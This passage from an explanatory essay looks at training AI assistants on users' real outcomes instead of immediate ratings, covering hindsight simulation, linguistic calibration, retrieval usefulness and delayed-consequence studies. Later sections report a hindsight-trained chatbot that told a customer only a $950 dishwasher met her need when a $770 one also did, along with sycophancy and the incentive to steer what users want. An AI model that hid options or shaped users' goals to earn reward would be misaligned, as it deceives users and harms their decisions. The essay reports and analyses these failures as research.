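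The chatbots' replies in the experiment were prepared in advance, so the 100 people who used each model saw replies from only ten scenarios. The statistical tests treat these people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. However, the hindsight model also did consistently better when the researchers compared the two models scenario by scenario. A more serious limit is that the decisions were much simpler than most real ones. Each participant had a stated requirement, and one fact settled whether a purchase met it, whereas nobody can look up whether magnesium will suit the migraine sufferer.

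The comparison may also overstate the advantage of hindsight training, because the other model learned from simulated ratings alone, whereas companies such as OpenAI combine ratings with checks of correctness and other signals. Both models were small, and a language model supplied all the feedback. To check that feedback, the researchers had 30 people compare the shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. This is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 85% of the time would still have about a 20% chance of agreeing in all ten scenarios.

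The benefits extended beyond shopping. On a test of whether models invent facts when answering questions, Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 before this training, 0.38 after training on immediate ratings and 0.52 after training with hindsight. The differences were much smaller on a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, with corresponding scores of 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

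No world model can reliably predict how an individual woman will respond to magnesium, but an assistant could give her a realistic estimate of the chance that it will help her and leave the choice to her. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model to give such estimates by rewarding it when its text helps readers make accurate forecasts.

A forecaster is calibrated if things she gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Whether a model meets this definition depends on its readers as well as its text. If readers take "magnesium may well help" to mean an 80% chance and the true figure is 40%, the answer is poorly calibrated for them.

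Calibrated forecasts are useful to people with different preferences. With the payoffs in the earlier example, the migraine sufferer should take the tablets if her chance of benefiting is above 50%, and the man who hardly minds a failed treatment should take them if his chance is above about 17%. If an answer leads both to forecast 40%, she will decline the tablets and he will take them, and both will have chosen well. An assistant that simply recommended the tablets could be right for only one of them.

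Band and colleagues would have preferred to reward the model for how well users' decisions turned out. They decided this was too difficult because someone would have to link a user's later decision to what the user had learned from an answer, then pass the result back to the model. Instead, they used trivia questions with known answers, and a language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject.

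The researchers first taught their model, Llama 2 7B, to express uncertainty. It wrote many paragraphs in response to each request, and another language model combined them into a summary that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer and 5% named another, the summary would express strong confidence in the first. The researchers then trained Llama 2 to write such summaries directly.

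Next came reinforcement learning. A simulated reader, built from two small language models, listed the possible answers it found in a paragraph and gave each one a probability. The main part of the reward was

reward = log(probability the reader gives to the correct answer)

A logarithmic score rewards honest uncertainty. Suppose the true chance that magnesium helps is 40%. A reader who forecasts 40% scores an average of 0.4 × log(0.4) + 0.6 × log(0.6) = −0.67, using natural logarithms. A forecast of 90% averages −1.42, and a forecast of 10% averages −0.98. No forecast has a higher average than the true 40%.

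Calibration isn't enough, because an answer that told every migraine sufferer "40%" could be perfectly calibrated and still hide important differences between them. Suppose magnesium helps 10% of one half and 70% of the other. The average reward is −0.67 if everyone forecasts 40%, but rises to −0.47 if the answer lets people in each half forecast their own chance. With the migraine sufferer's payoffs, telling the halves apart would add an average of 2 points per person, because people in the second half would now take the tablets and gain 4 each. Band and colleagues also checked that their model expressed a wide range of confidence levels instead of repeating its average accuracy.

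On trivia questions, readers made better-calibrated forecasts from the linguistically calibrated model's text than from the text of a version of Llama 2 trained to be factually correct, and they were at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. Simulated readers also did better on science and biomedical questions that the model hadn't trained on.

The researchers told the human readers to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment doesn't show how people combine an answer with their own beliefs. Someone who already trusts magnesium might read "40%" as encouragement. The reward also depends on which questions the researchers ask. If no training question concerned kidney disease, a model could help readers forecast whether magnesium reduces headaches and never mention the disease. When the researchers asked for short biographies, their models made less precise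 claims, which are easier to get right. A vague answer about magnesium might likewise be accurate but leave out the dose.

### Retrieval for a language model

Usefulness is much easier to measure when the reader is a language model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. *Beyond Relevance* explains that a document's value in this setting is how much it improves the answer.

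Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the correct answer to a question. Adding a clinical summary to its input raises the probability to 0.8, adding a general article about magnesium leaves it at 0.3, and adding a shop's page lowers it to 0.1. If each page's score is the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, the summary scores 0.98, the article 0 and the shop's page −1.10. All three pages are on topic, but only the summary makes the correct answer more likely.

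This works because researchers can run the same model with and without a page, which they can't do with a person, and can immediately score its answer against a known one. Some methods also use the words a model writes with low confidence to work out what it needs to look up, which is a more direct way to find gaps in knowledge than anyone has with people.

A page's usefulness still depends on the reader. A page that supplies a missing fact to one model is redundant for another that learned the fact in training. Usefulness also depends on which other pages the model is given, since two pages may be useful only together, as in Wilson's example of a bus timetable and a used-car price guide. Most methods ignore such combinations and score each page separately.

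Developers can use the same measure for training. In systems that search repeatedly, a language model writes queries, reads the results and answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, using rewards for good answers. The search engine usually stays the same, so the model learns to search better with an engine that still ranks pages by how well they match the query.

Correctness is a better target than topical relevance, but it still doesn't measure what users decide. The models that Bean and colleagues tested could already name relevant conditions, and better documents wouldn't have fixed the problems in their conversations with users.

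### What developers say they aim for

AI companies say they want to do more than please users. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether users leave "having done what [they] came for". OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits are a doubtful measure of usefulness. If magnesium works, the migraine sufferer may have no reason to ask about headaches again, whereas if it fails, she may come back for another suggestion. People may also return because they enjoy being flattered. But someone who gets bad advice may stop using the assistant, and an immediate rating can't show that. Researchers therefore need to test how well return visits track benefit by comparing them with outcomes.

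After the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", but it didn't explain in the post how it does this or publish any results. It also described working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write rubrics for judging complex conversations. Expert rubrics can catch errors that users miss, but they assess the assistant's answers and don't measure what users do afterwards.

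Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its assistant, Claude, to behave, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. The migraine sufferer's immediate desire might be to know a dose, while her final goal is fewer attacks without new problems. A good answer would give her what she asked for and mention kidney disease, but leave the choice to her. Anthropic also warns against encouraging people to rely on Claude in ways they wouldn't "endorse on reflection", a test that resembles a hindsight rating.

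The constitution's account of helpfulness sets goals for Claude but doesn't include a way to measure whether users make better decisions. One stated hope is that people will leave conversations "feeling better off". A satisfaction survey could measure that feeling, but people can feel better off without being so. Anthropic says it will be open about gaps between its intentions and Claude's behaviour, for example in the reports it publishes with new models. Those reports can show whether a model follows the constitution's principles, but finding out whether this leads to better decisions requires data on users.

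### Delay and luck

If developers did collect real outcomes, the results would arrive late and depend heavily on luck. By the time the migraine sufferer reports on her headaches, the company may have replaced the model that advised her.

Luck is the easier problem. Suppose that 55% of people do well after reading answer A and 50% after reading answer B. If researchers compare one person from each group, the results will differ about half the time, and in 55% of those cases the person who did well will have read A. With about 270 pairs whose results differ, there is a 95% chance that the majority will favour A. By contrast, collecting more ratings doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share.

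Delay forces a choice about how long to wait. Liang and colleagues work out how much a limited look ahead can miss. If U is a sum of monthly benefits between 0 and 1, and each month counts γ times as much as the one before, the largest possible error in comparing two policies after looking N months ahead is

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the total can't exceed 10. Looking three months ahead leaves an error of up to 6.6, and looking 24 months ahead reduces that to 0.7. These are worst cases, and most advice about televisions shows its value much sooner. But when advice has slow effects, a developer who waits only a few weeks could reward an answer that looks good early and does harm later.

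Some recent work trains models on delayed outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that uses public sources to write questions about future events and asks an AI agent for the probability of each event. The system stores the agent's work and, once the event's result is known, adds the result as a training reward. These results are unusually convenient for training because they are public and the same for everyone, whereas the outcome of a user's decision is private, depends on her goals and may change because of what the assistant told her.

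*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies decisions whose effects take weeks to appear. An AI agent buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If it fails to deliver a restaurant's full order, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. Nine leading models faced customers like this in 323 simulated quarters. The models recorded that their own short deliveries were linked to the falling orders in 69 of those quarters, but they also protected all six restaurants and caterers within three days of making the note in only 12 of the 69.

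The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from saved points in earlier runs, and tested it on a business it hadn't seen. The trained model broke its commitments to customers less often than the untrained model did under the same instructions, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the 95% interval runs from a decrease of about $700 to an increase of about $3,700, and the trained model still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter. In this experiment, training on delayed consequences made large losses less common but didn't clearly raise profit.

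A simulator also lets researchers replay the same situation with a different decision. But if the consequences depend on people, the simulator has to represent those people accurately. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (2026) reports that language models are poor stand-ins for students with a mistaken belief. When given feedback, the models drop the belief and solve the problem again, whether or not the feedback addresses the mistake. Models that are better at solving problems do this more. An assistant trained on such simulated users could learn that a vague correction is enough to change someone's mind.

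One safeguard is to train a model in simulation and test it with people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does this with an assistant that asks clarifying questions, and measures the quality of the result and the effort the assistant requires of real users. Such a test can reveal a problem in the simulation before the assistant is released, provided the test includes the decisions that users will later face.

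### Privacy

A company would have to collect information about the migraine sufferer's health for months after a short conversation to learn whether she took magnesium and how she fared. Many people would reasonably refuse. Simulations and trivia questions with known answers don't require this personal information, which is a practical reason to use them even though they are less realistic.

Companies also don't need outcomes from every user. They could pay volunteers to report what they decided, then use those reports to check whether a signal that costs less to collect predicts benefit. But volunteers may differ from other users, especially if people with the most sensitive problems decline to take part.

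Adding random errors to reports offers some further protection. Suppose each volunteer's phone sends her true answer to "Did this turn out well?" with 75% probability and the opposite answer otherwise. Nobody who sees one report can be sure what she answered, but the company can still estimate the average. If 55% of one assistant's users and 50% of another's do well, the reported figures will be 52.5% and 50%. Because this halves the difference, the trial needs about four times as many people. This method protects a single answer well but would be much harder to apply to the full conversation, which the company needs to know what advice it is rewarding.

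### Whose idea of a good outcome

Someone has to define the outcome before a model can learn from it, and a doctor may define it differently from the migraine sufferer. Rating-based training leaves more room for her preferences, since she can at least give a low score to an assistant that lectures her.

Hindsight simulation can judge outcomes by the user's goals instead of the developer's. Liang and colleagues score purchases against the customer's own requirement, and they suggest adapting the simulation to users' different preferences and attitudes to risk. The difficulty is then finding out what those preferences are. Linguistic calibration avoids part of this problem because the reward depends on whether the reader's beliefs are accurate, and the reader decides what to do with them.

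OpenAI takes a similar position on some personal questions. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, it wants ChatGPT to ask questions and help her weigh the considerations without telling her what to do. That respects her choice, but it could frustrate someone who has thought about it for months and wants a frank opinion. In its constitution, Anthropic also treats excessive caution as a drawback. Always withholding a recommendation would therefore not settle the disagreement about paternalism.

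### Steering people towards outcomes that score well

A model trained on outcomes has an incentive to influence which outcomes occur. In the shopping experiment, a chatbot that talked everyone out of buying would have scored 0, better than the −0.16 of the model trained on immediate ratings. The hindsight model scored 0.43, so it didn't simply do this, but the incentive could matter more where good outcomes are rare. For example, a medical assistant scored on whether its users recover might discourage very sick people from using it.

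A chatbot can also avoid complaints by hiding alternatives. Liang and colleagues describe a simulated customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one did. She had no reason to complain after buying it, because it met her requirement and she had learned only about the item she bought. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1 on the researchers' own measure. Showing customers the facts about every option, which the researchers call oracle hindsight, should remove the reward for hiding the cheaper one. For most real decisions, though, nobody knows what all the other options would have led to.

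The assistant could also change what the user wants. If it persuades her to expect less relief from her headaches, she will be more easily satisfied with the treatment she chooses. Recording her goals before the conversation guards against this, but the assistant then gets no credit for helping her realise that she had the wrong goal.

The danger is greater when the rewarded outcome serves someone other than the reader. A shop could reward a chatbot for completed sales, and a political campaign could reward one for votes. Sales and votes are consequences of what people read, but they don't measure whether the reader chose well. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study the misalignment that can emerge when language models compete for audiences in this way. A shop that also counted returns would come closer to measuring the customer's interests, but it would miss cases like the dishwasher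 buyer's, because she would still have kept her purchase.
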